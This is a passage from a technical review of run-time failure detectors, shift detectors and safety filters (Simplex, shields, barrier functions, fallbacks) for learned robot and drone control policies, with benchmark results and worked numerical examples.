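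### Two verified policies on a real quadrotor

Cao and colleagues then ran the best verified policy from each method on real machines, without further training. On the cart-pole, they started the cart 28 centimetres from its target. Only the plain evolved policy balanced the pole reliably at both control rates, 50 and 100 decisions a second. The evolved residual policy oscillated slightly at 50 and continuously at 100, and both reinforcement learning methods did worse.

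The quadrotor had to fly from point to point in an indoor cage. Both policies had passed the same statistical test, but only the plain evolved policy completed the task. The evolved residual policy crashed at both 50 and 100 decisions a second. Residual policies had looked better in simulation, where more network sizes passed the test and the verified regions were larger on average.

Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes mainly to the linear controller, which relies on an approximate model of the drone and performs much worse when that model is wrong. The network had learned to correct the controller in simulation and could not adapt to the real drone. As evidence, they cite results from the drone manufacturer's more detailed simulator, where the mismatch was small and the residual policy flew better than the plain one. Training had included random noise in the sensors and motors, but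 that noise averaged zero, so it did not prepare the policy for a constant error in the model.

Results in the companion paper suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Curcio and colleagues flew the same model of drone with the same kind of linear controller but no network. The drone was slow but finished the course in still air, and failed only when a powerful fan blew at it. The crashes may therefore have required both an inaccurate linear controller and a network trained to correct different errors.

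Curcio and colleagues also propose judging whether a policy is ready for deployment by the size of its verified region. They point out that policies from the first round of the cycle, which had passed the test only on the small initial region, often failed later. One could not balance the real cart-pole, and neither of the two quadrotor policies completed its course in the manufacturer's simulator. The final policies flew the real drone even with the fan on, and the one trained with noise followed the course most closely. The residual policy's crashes, however, show that the size of the region did not predict which policy structure would work on a real drone, though a larger region may be a good sign when two policies have the same structure.

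The real flights are also too few to give a useful failure rate. Even five flights without a crash would show, at 99 per cent confidence, only that a policy fails less than 60 per cent of the time.

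## Detecting a shift while the system runs

A run-time detector can warn that a worn motor or a drifting sensor has made the failure rate measured in testing invalid. It compares current measurements with recordings of normal operation, turns the difference into a score at each step, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This works only if the recordings contain the normal variation the machine will meet. For example, a detector built from simulator recordings may raise an alarm as soon as a real drone takes off, and one built from recordings of a worn drone will treat the wear as normal.

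### What a detector can measure

The simplest detectors look at one observation at a time. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an observation x is:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average normal observation, and the matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and which readings vary together. For example, a motor's speed and current might normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, the distance is 4.2. If the speed is 1 standard deviation above average and the current is 1 below, the distance is 20, although each reading is closer to its own average.

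This distance misses shifts that leave the readings in a normal combination. For example, the earlier drone with an extra 200 grams on board has normal readings while it is level and motionless. A late reading also looks normal, because it was correct a moment ago. The formula also assumes that normal observations form a single oval cloud. For a robot that either stands or runs, it may therefore give a low score to a state halfway between the two, even though that state never occurs. Kernel density estimation (KDE) avoids this problem by scoring an observation by how many recorded observations lie near it, but with many sensors there are rarely enough of them nearby.

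A window of recent observations can show flicker, oscillation and sudden jumps, which a single observation can't. After a shift, however, the old, normal readings in the window weaken the evidence until new ones replace them.

Another approach uses a learned model of the machine's dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws several random predictions from each of several networks and scores the closest one:

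z = smallest value of ‖s′ − ŝ‖² over all predictions ŝ

where s′ is the state that actually followed. Suppose the 1-kilogram drone commands 12 newtons of thrust and makes 100 decisions a second. The model predicts that its upward speed will increase by 0.022 metres per second in one step. With the extra 200 grams, it increases by only 0.002, so the payload shows up as an error of 0.02. But if an altimeter reads a metre too high, the readings before and after the step are both wrong by a metre, and a model that predicts changes in height sees no error. Dynamics models can also miss unfamiliar states in which the motion is still easy to predict.

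Ensemble disagreement measures the spread between the networks' predictions without comparing them with what happened next. It tends to rise in states with little training data, but when the heavier drone is in a familiar state, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction.

Some detectors use the policy's uncertainty, for example how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions. But a policy can be wrong without being uncertain, because training does not constrain its output in states it never visited. Detectors can also track progress on the task, such as whether a robot has reached the next room by the usual time. This can reveal a failure in which every step looks normal, but only after a delay.

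### Adding up small errors

A worn motor may cause an error at each step that is no larger than ordinary noise. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from 1954, adds such errors up:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the latest error, ν is the average error in normal operation, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. In normal operation, the allowance keeps bringing g back to zero.

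For the drone, e is the predicted gain in speed minus the actual gain. Without the payload, e has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The payload raises the average by 0.02, which is too small a change to detect from a single step. With k set to 0.01, g then grows by about 0.01 per step. The table shows the results for three thresholds, using a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors.

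| Threshold | Average time to detect the payload | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 0.2 | 0.2 seconds | 24 minutes |
| 0.3 | 0.3 seconds | 2 days 10 hours |

A short extra delay therefore removes almost all the false alarms. The delay helps less with real errors, because a gust may push the drone the same way for a whole second, making g grow as it would with a payload.

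CUSUM can miss faults that last only a few steps. It also misses shifts smaller than the allowance. For example, a 50-gram payload changes the average error by only 0.006, so the cumulative sum g never builds up steadily.

### Nine faults in a lunar lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight readings and four possible actions. They trained one policy, froze it, and fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights. They then recorded 20 flights with each of nine faults. Flights lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166.

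The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the nine faults. The last column gives the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95 per cent of faulty ones.

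| Detector | AUROC | Steps until alarm | Normal steps flagged, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 | 38 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 | 38 |
| KDE | 0.730 | 163 | 61 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 | 64 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 | 67 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 262 | 74 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81 |

The time-series detector summarises a window of recent observations. The autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce normal observations, so it should reproduce abnormal ones less well. Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart.

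PEDM was the best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones but the slowest to raise an alarm. At 50 decisions a second, its average delay was 5.4 seconds, compared with one second for the detector using time-series features. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. Faulty steps often scored higher than normal steps from the same point in a flight but didn't reach PEDM's threshold. A flight without an alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps, so the average also includes missed faults.

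The results depended strongly on the fault:

| Fault | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | Its delay, steps | Shortest delay of any detector, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden offset and wider spread | KDE | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
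| Late readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |
| Stuck engine command | KDE | 0.919 | 45 | 32 |
| Every movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 | 27 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 | 146 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |

Late readings and the main-engine fault were hard for every detector to catch. PEDM did not detect the main-engine fault in time on any of the 20 flights. The shorter delays in the last column do not show better detection of these two faults, because the detectors that produced them had AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.470, about the same as guessing. Many of their alarms were probably false and just happened to come after the fault began.

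The faults were also severe. PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.927 when every movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 when movements were 15 per cent too large, which is closer to ordinary wear.

The researchers added the five sensor faults to finished recordings, so the policy never reacted to the false readings. A sensor delay during a live run could make the lander oscillate, and the oscillation might be easier to detect than the delay itself.

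Scores can rise during a normal flight, for example as the lander nears the ground. Comparing steps after the fault with earlier steps of the same flight gave Lyapunov divergence an AUROC of 0.901, but the same comparison gave 0.812 on flights without a fault. The tables avoid this problem by comparing each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free flight.

The benchmark covers one policy in one environment. In a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same researchers tested 15 detectors in six environments with ten policies each. Their new detector, ACTI, compares how well a forward network predicts the next state with how well a backward network reconstructs the previous one. It reached an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. A version without the backward network did about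 as well and raised alarms sooner, so they recommend it. Much of the gain came from averaging scores over 20 steps, which added 0.040 in one test, while including the action added 0.010.

Those higher scores do not show that the hard faults are solved, because the main comparison included only the four faults that met the researchers' requirements in all six environments. Three of these affected the readings and had already been easy to detect on LunarLander, and the fourth was the stuck command. Late readings and the main-engine type of fault each failed to meet the requirements in four environments.

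### Why the threshold matters

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a device has to use one. If a detector flags 1 per cent of normal steps, a policy that makes 50 decisions a second gets a false alarm every two seconds on average. At the threshold that catches 95 per cent of faulty steps, PEDM would flag 38 per cent of normal ones, or 19 a second. To average no more than one false alarm an hour, a detector would have to flag at most 1 in 180,000 normal steps.

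The amount of normal flight data also limits how well an engineer can set the threshold. Thirty flights of 500 steps contain 15,000 steps, or five minutes of flight at 50 steps per second. That is far too little to show that false alarms occur no more than once an hour. By the 3/n rule for clean trials, showing this would take about three hours of normal flight without an alarm, and longer if successive errors are correlated.

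An engineer can reduce false alarms by requiring several high scores in a row before raising an alarm. If each score had an independent 1 per cent chance of being a false alarm, five in a row would occur once in ten billion attempts, but successive scores are rarely independent because one gust affects many of them. A safer method is to record the highest score from each complete normal flight and set the threshold from those values. The false-alarm rate then applies to whole flights, so it holds even when the steps within a flight are closely related.

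### Two features instead of 794

DEXTER, a detector from 2024, calculates 794 features of each sensor's recent readings. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced them with two. One is the average of the last ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the previous nine:

similarity = c · exp(−d / σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences, and c and σ are settings chosen in advance. A steady reading gives a value near c, and a jumpy one gives a value near 0. DEEDEE then scores the two features with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees in which unusual points are easy to separate from the rest. Each sensor has its own forest, and the final score is the average.

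The next table averages the published AUROCs over groups of tests on a pole-balancing task and two simulated robot arms, Pusher and Reacher.

| Disturbance | Tests | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the readings, related from step to step | 12 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| The same kind of noise in the dynamics | 12 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Altered actions, masses or forces, Pusher | 10 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
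| Altered actions, masses or forces, Reacher | 10 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

DEEDEE's two features are enough to detect many kinds of noise, but they work less well for some physical changes. On four of the five severe changes to Reacher, DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99. DEEDEE uses only the readings, so it can't check whether an action had its usual effect.

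DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds on a desktop graphics processor, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The claim of a roughly 600-fold reduction is based on these training times. Training happens before deployment, though, so these times do not show how fast each detector would run on a small device.

### What a detection guarantee covers

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, build a detector from five networks trained to reconstruct the next state, given the current one. Familiar transitions should produce small reconstruction errors. As in conformal prediction, they rank errors collected from the training environment and set a threshold so that a fraction δ of them lies below it. The detector raises an alarm if all five networks' errors are above the threshold. According to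 the paper, this guarantees that it detects a fraction 1 − δ of abnormal transitions.

The calibration data contains only normal transitions, so the guarantee also requires abnormal transitions to be at least as hard to reconstruct as normal ones. This assumption can be false. If a sensor freezes and repeats its last value, the next reading may be easier to reconstruct than usual.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee leads to many false alarms. With δ at 5 per cent, 95 per cent of normal errors also exceed the threshold. Because all five networks must agree, between 75 and 95 per cent of normal steps would trigger an alarm, and the guaranteed detection rate falls to 75 per cent. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and that their networks can represent only Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distributions of the next state.

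The detector performed well in their tests, which included 2,000 episodes in each of four environments. Its overall AUROC ranged from 0.759 to 0.875, compared with 0.648 to 0.799 for PEDM. These results support the choice of score but do not test the guarantee, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

### Robots that plan several movements at once

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor for robot policies that generate a short plan of future movements and make a new plan before the old one ends. These generative policies sample each plan from a learned distribution and usually learn from human demonstrations rather than by trial and error.

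STAC, one of Sentinel's two parts, samples many plans at each decision and compares them with those from the previous decision over the period both sets cover. If the robot planned to pass an obstacle on the left and now plans to pass it on the right, the difference is large. STAC adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful runs. A robot can put an object in the wrong place while its plans stay consistent, so Sentinel also sends video to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress.

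The two parts of Sentinel caught different failures. In tests where most failures came from a lack of progress, STAC alone caught 44 per cent of failures and the full monitor caught 93 per cent. When a real robot pushed a chair into place, Sentinel detected all ten failed runs, in 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

STAC's guarantee covers only false alarms. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, the probability of an alarm at any point during the run is at most a chosen level. With ten calibration runs, as in the chair test, the lowest level that conformal prediction can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Agia and colleagues point out that a guarantee of detecting failures would require examples of failed runs.

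Adding up scores over a whole run can also delay alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that running totals identify failures largely because failed runs last longer. Their monitor, FIPER, uses only recent steps. Over five tasks, it raised alarms after 30 per cent of the time limit on average, compared with 42 per cent for STAC, and was also more accurate.

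A small quadrotor policy usually calculates only one command from each observation. STAC compares plans, so it doesn't apply to such a policy, but a check on progress towards the target would.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A drone may fly well over snow that its camera has never recorded, yet crash in the kind of gust that was common in training. *EqC* (2026) describes similar cases in robot manipulation, where policies can succeed in new scenes but often fail in normal ones because an object slips, something blocks the view or small control errors build up.

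In one of Sentinel's simulated tests, two robots had to close a box whose size differed from those in training, and they succeeded 41 per cent of the time. Three detectors that measured the unfamiliarity of the observations flagged every successful run. STAC flagged 7 per cent of the successful runs and caught 99 per cent of the failures.

FIPER reduces false alarms by raising an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain. With its most accurate setting, it caught 91 per cent of failures but also flagged 35 per cent of successful runs. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95 per cent of successful runs. The stricter rule can still miss a policy that makes confident mistakes in a familiar scene.

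Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch. In their experiments, the monitor that best recognised unfamiliar data was not always the best at catching errors.

An alarm about a harmless shift can still be useful. If a drone passed 459 test flights in light wind and now flies well in strong wind, those tests no longer support its 1 per cent limit. The operator needs to know this, but the drone may not need to land. Separate alarms therefore make sense for conditions the tests didn't cover and for signs of failure.

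A shift can also make the failure detector itself less reliable. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that new scenes, instructions or hardware can change the internal signals that a detector uses to predict failure. Training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered examples improved its results, but the formal guarantee still doesn't hold under arbitrary shifts.

### Room for a detector on the device

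The simplest detectors fit in the memory of almost any edge device. For a drone with twelve state variables, the Mahalanobis distance requires storing twelve averages and the 78 distinct entries of a symmetric matrix, which together take up 360 bytes at 32 bits each. CUSUM needs one running total per monitored error, plus its settings.

Learned detectors can be larger than the policy they monitor. At four bytes per parameter, the 2,084-parameter quadrotor policy of Eschmann and colleagues would take up about 8 kilobytes. Five dynamics networks for the same drone, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, would have about 34,000 parameters and take up 136 kilobytes. DEEDEE needs only ten recent readings per sensor, but its forests also take up memory. With common default settings of 100 trees built from 256 samples each, one sensor's forest could have 51,100 nodes, or about 400 kilobytes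 at 8 bytes per node. Engineers would have to use far fewer trees on a microcontroller.

Published speeds have to be measured again on the device. In the follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues measured 1.7 microseconds per step for ACTI and 222 for PEDM. These times suggest that ACTI needs much less computation than PEDM, but a 128 MHz microcontroller completes only 218 clock cycles in 1.7 microseconds, which is too few to run two neural networks of any useful size.

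Sentinel needs far more computing power. Its STAC component sampled 32 to 256 plans per decision on a graphics processor. Its vision-language model ran in the cloud and took 14 seconds on average to respond in 2024, so it suits detecting failures that develop slowly on robots with a network connection.

In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) used a camera-based detector to trigger emergency stops on a Duckiebot, a small educational robot car, with a success rate of 87.5 per cent. *Demo Abstract* (2022) describes a later demonstration on a Duckiebot with 2 gigabytes of memory, in which falling confetti stood in for snow. The detector responded within 800 milliseconds and stopped the car in time. But together with programs for recognising objects and following the lane, it used all the memory and nearly all the processor's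 capacity. A drone flying at 5 metres per second would travel 4 metres in 800 milliseconds, before a fallback controller could take over.

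## Safety filters and fallback controllers

Safety filters and fallback controllers leave the learned network unchanged and assume it may fail at any moment. Safety then depends on the fallback, the monitor and their model of the machine, and changed conditions can make these unreliable too.

### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor can switch control between it and a fallback controller. The fallback is easier to analyse and can bring the machine to safety from a known set of states. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits its co-author Lui Sha with pioneering this architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback need not do everything the learned controller does. For example, a delivery robot's fallback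 may only be able to stop the robot.

The monitor lets the learned controller act as long as the fallback could still recover from the resulting state. The earlier machine, which drifts away from its target, follows x′ = 1.1x + 0.2u. If u is limited to values between −1 and 1, the fallback can at best push back at full strength. This moves the machine from x = 1.9 to 1.89 and eventually to the target, but from 2.1 the machine moves to 2.11 and keeps drifting away. The recoverable region is therefore −2 < x < 2.

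The monitor has to predict the next state and switch to the fallback before the learned controller's command takes effect. If it checked only the current state, it would allow u = 1 at x = 1.9, and the next state would be 2.29, where the fallback can no longer help.

The recoverable region depends on the fallback and the machine, so engineers can retrain the network without recalculating the region. They do need to recalculate it if the machine changes. If the coefficient rises from 1.1 to 1.25, for example, the fallback can recover only from states within 0.8 of the target, but the old monitor would not switch to it until the state was 2 away.

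### A braking rule on a wet floor

For a robot that can stop, the switching rule can be a distance. The robot needs

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, needs 0.7 metres to stop. It travels 0.2 metres before the brakes act and 0.5 metres while braking. A monitor could let the learned policy drive until an obstacle is 0.7 metres away and then apply the brakes. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, it has to add 0.2 metres to this threshold for the movement between checks.

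On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres to stop. A rule set at 0.7 metres now acts too late, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second, even though the monitor and the fallback both work as designed.

An engineer could always assume a wet floor, but the robot would then brake half a metre too early on a dry one. The engineer could also limit the speed to just under 1.5 metres per second so that the robot could stop within 0.7 metres on either floor. Measuring the floor's grip is difficult because gentle braking may slow the robot equally on both floors, and only hard braking reveals the difference.

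The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. The laser-based detector that Bansal and colleagues build on is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x only if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection program. If k is 0.02 and b is 10 centimetres, for example, detection of a 12-centimetre kerb is guaranteed only within 1 metre, which is soon enough on the dry floor but too late on the wet one.

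### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two working versions of the Simplex architecture, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In each, a hypervisor, which divides one computer into separate parts, isolated the neural network from the monitor, the fallback controller and the motors. A crash or cyberattack in the neural network's part should therefore leave the monitor and fallback controller running.

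Their first machine was a pendulum that a motor balances upright on a rotating arm. The learned controller had 769 parameters and came from an evolution strategy. The fallback was a conventional linear controller, and the researchers approximated its recoverable region by an ellipsoid:

xᵀPx < 1

Here x holds the two angles and their rates of change, and the matrix P sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side is an index of instability. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1. In the test, a strong push drove the pendulum towards instability under the network, the fallback steadied it, and the network resumed control.

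The index took less than half a microsecond to calculate, but the full exchange with the network took up to 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor treated a missing answer from the network as a reason to switch.

Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction of the next state because time was short and the ellipsoid was smaller than the true region. They observed no failures caused by this omission. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state from which the fallback failed. A larger change, such as a much heavier pendulum, would need a new check.

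The second machine was a wheeled rover driven along a corridor by a reinforcement learning policy. As an obstacle came closer, the safe side limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. The limits are therefore specific to that floor, like the 0.7 metres in the braking example.

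When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more than usual, probably because the network had never driven so fast, but the speed limits kept it under control, and it finished the course.

The sideways limits were a weaker safeguard. Nesti and colleagues made them small to avoid constant false stops in a corridor about 2 metres wide, and considered this acceptable partly because the network's speed commands were capped at 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that cap. The rover did not crash, but there were too few demonstrations to estimate how often it would.

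### Recovery regions for the current conditions

A single recoverable region has to hold in every condition the machine may meet, so it can be very small. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate many regions in advance and use only those that apply to the current conditions. Their robot has to stay within 1 metre of a path. Its fallback steers towards a point further along the path, and how well it recovers depends on how sharply the path bends.

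Before deployment, a program divides the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and uses reachability analysis to find, for each range, the region of positions and headings from which the fallback returns to the path without breaking the limit. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. During use, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and checks whether the predicted state lies in all the regions for that stretch. The robot has two fallbacks, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that can take over once the error has shrunk.

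In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the researchers replaced the learned controller with a copy of the fallback and reversed the copy's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path, even though the monitor checked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The next table shows results from further fault-injection tests on circular paths, both in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and on the real robot.

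| Steps the monitor looks ahead | Largest deviation on a circle, realistic simulator | Largest deviation on a circle, real robot | Violations on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 5 | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 |
| 10 | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 |
| 15 | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 |

The equations behind the proof assume that the robot can change its speed and direction instantly, but a real robot takes time to respond and its wheels slip. A longer look-ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which leaves room for these effects. With ten steps, the simulated robot also stayed within 0.9 metres of a wavy path. But the researchers found the right length by experiment, so the real robot's safety depends on those tests as well as the proof. Even if the 70 interventions were independent, they would show only that fewer than 6.4 per cent fail,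 at 99 per cent confidence. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits to the equations. In a final test on an urban track, the monitor looked 12 steps ahead while supervising a network trained to imitate a human driver. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in all three runs, not counting the start and end.

The estimate of the conditions can also be wrong. Averaging the curvature over a long stretch of path removes noise but can hide a sharp bend, so the monitor may use a region that is too large. On the robot's desktop-class processor, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 available, but it would take longer on a microcontroller.

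### Shields for finite models

A shield blocks individual actions and lets the policy's other actions through. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes shields that enforce temporal-logic specifications while a policy is learning, and the same mechanism can protect a frozen policy. If the system has a finite number of states, a program can compute in advance which actions always leave a safe way to continue.

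Suppose a robot in a row of cells must never run out of power away from its charger. It can move one cell outwards, move one cell back or wait, and each choice uses one unit of charge. At distance d with b units left, it can reach the charger if b is at least d. Moving outwards leaves it at distance d + 1 with b − 1 units, so the shield allows this only if b is at least d + 2. For example, a robot three cells from the charger with four units left may wait or move back, but not move outwards.

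Distances from 0 to 10 and charge levels from 0 to 20 give 231 states. Storing one bit per state for each of the three actions takes a table of 87 bytes, which fits on any microcontroller. A drone with twelve continuous state variables would need a much larger table.

The table also depends on the designer's assumptions. If cold weather doubles the charge needed for each move, a robot three cells from home needs six units to get back. With five units left, it can't, but the shield still counts this state as safe because the table assumes one unit per move.

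### Finding the nearest safe action

A barrier-function filter works with continuous commands. It uses the function h, which is positive in safe states, and looks for the command u closest to the policy's proposal p:

minimise ‖u − p‖² subject to (rate of change of h under u) ≥ −α · h

The command must also stay within the machine's limits. In the earlier training example, a robot half a metre from an obstacle could approach at no more than 1 metre per second. Suppose that the obstacle lies in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the policy proposes a velocity of (2, 1). The approach speed is then

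0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 metres per second

which is 1 too fast. The filter subtracts 1 metre per second in the direction of the obstacle and gets (1.4, 0.2). The robot keeps as much of its intended movement as the condition allows, and passes the obstacle instead of stopping.

With a single condition, the filter needs a few multiplications. With several obstacles, it has to solve a small optimisation problem at every decision. Jäger and colleagues point out that this problem is convex, and so comparatively easy, only when the command enters the equations of motion linearly. Otherwise it is hard to guarantee an answer in time.

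There may also be no safe command for the filter to send. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that detects an obstacle 0.4 metres away cannot stop in time if its brakes slow it at 4 metres per second squared, because it needs 0.5 metres even without a reaction delay. The filter therefore needs a rule for this case, such as braking fully. The equations it uses to predict the robot's motion can also be wrong. If the motors respond later than the equations assume, the robot keeps approaching the obstacle at its old speed for a short time after the filter has corrected the command.

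### Caution, chattering and computing time

Near the edge of the safe region, tiny changes in the state can make a filter switch its correction on and off many times a second. This chattering wears out motors. Blending avoids abrupt changes by mixing the policy's commands with the fallback controller's, in proportions that depend on how dangerous the state is. However, the commands can cancel out. If the policy steers left round an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture sends the vehicle straight into it.

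Another method computes the reachable set at run time from the machine's current state. This allows more freedom than a region computed in advance for all conditions, but the calculation may not finish in time on a small processor. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Jäger and colleagues, which does not cover shields.

| Method | Effect on an unsafe command | Computing during use | Chattering | Main cause of excess caution |
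|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback takes over for a while | Low with a precalculated region | Low if the hand-back rule is strict | The region is smaller than it could be |
| Shield | An allowed action replaces it | Very low with a table | Possible | Coarse states and worst-case transitions |
| Barrier-function filter | The smallest sufficient correction | An optimisation at each decision | Likely near the edge | A cautious h or a small α |
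| Blending | The fallback gains influence gradually | Adjustable | Low | The fallback gains influence too early |
| Reachability during use | The fallback takes over | High | Depends on the hand-back rule | Overestimated sets |

A precomputed region or a small table is usually the easiest to fit on a microcontroller. A barrier-function filter interferes less with the policy when its optimisation is simple and the model is accurate.

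Bansal and colleagues also try to reduce unnecessary stops, by having the safety layer send the violated limits back to the learned controller, which calculates a new action. The vehicle carries out the new action if it passes the check; otherwise, the safety layer overrides it. Their proof assumes that the check never accepts an unsafe action, that a safe action always exists and that the vehicle stays within its stated operating conditions. The second calculation takes time. At 2 metres per second, the braking robot travels another 0.2 metres during a 0.1-second delay.

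### Machines that cannot simply stop

A rover can stay stopped until help arrives, but an inverted pendulum or a drone falls as soon as its controller stops. The fallback for such a machine has to keep controlling it, possibly in the same conditions that made the learned policy fail.

A drone descending at 5 metres per second can stop within 1.3 metres at full thrust if its motors can lift twice its weight. If wear reduces their maximum thrust to 1.5 times the drone's weight, it needs 2.6 metres, and at 1.2 times it needs 6.4 metres. Losing a quarter of the original thrust therefore doubles the height at which the fallback controller must take over. If maximum thrust falls below the drone's weight, no controller can stop the descent.

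A simple fallback can also handle a shift worse than the policy it replaces, as the linear controller did in the fan test by Curcio and colleagues. A monitor that switched to that controller whenever it detected strong wind would have caused the failure it was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback under the same shifts as the policy, starting from the difficult states in which it would take over.

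A fallback controller that lands the aircraft requires clear ground and usable sensors. A collision that corrupts the position estimate can disable the policy, the monitor and the fallback together if all three rely on that estimate. Running them as separate software gives little protection against this failure.

### Handing control back

Switching between controllers too often can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose a machine has two errors, p and q. At each step, controller A changes them to (2q, 0) and controller B changes them to (0, 2p). Used alone, either controller removes both errors within two steps. But if the errors start at (1, 0) and the controllers alternate with B first, the errors become (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), doubling at each step.

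In this example, keeping each controller in charge for at least two steps solves the problem. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses such a minimum period, called a dwell time, before the learned controller may return. The group's 2026 design instead waits until the robot has reached a small region around the path, so the wait lasts as long as the recovery takes. The pendulum's gap between 1 and 0.1 has the same purpose. At an index of 0.1, the state is within about a third of the distance from the target to the boundary.

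These rules check whether the machine has recovered, but not whether the cause of the problem is gone. The learned policy can safely resume after a push, but if a motor has worn, it may drive the drone back to the boundary and trigger the fallback again. Several switches in a short time are a reason to keep the fallback in control and end the flight. The rover's rule that a person must approve the restart is even safer, but it only suits a machine that can wait.

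### Default policies in networks

In a communications network, the fallback can be the conventional method that operators already use, which provides acceptable service but seldom comes with a safety proof. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) applied this approach to Pensieve, the video-streaming policy from the Puffer trial. When the monitor flagged Pensieve as unreliable, the system reverted to the simple buffer rule from the same trial.

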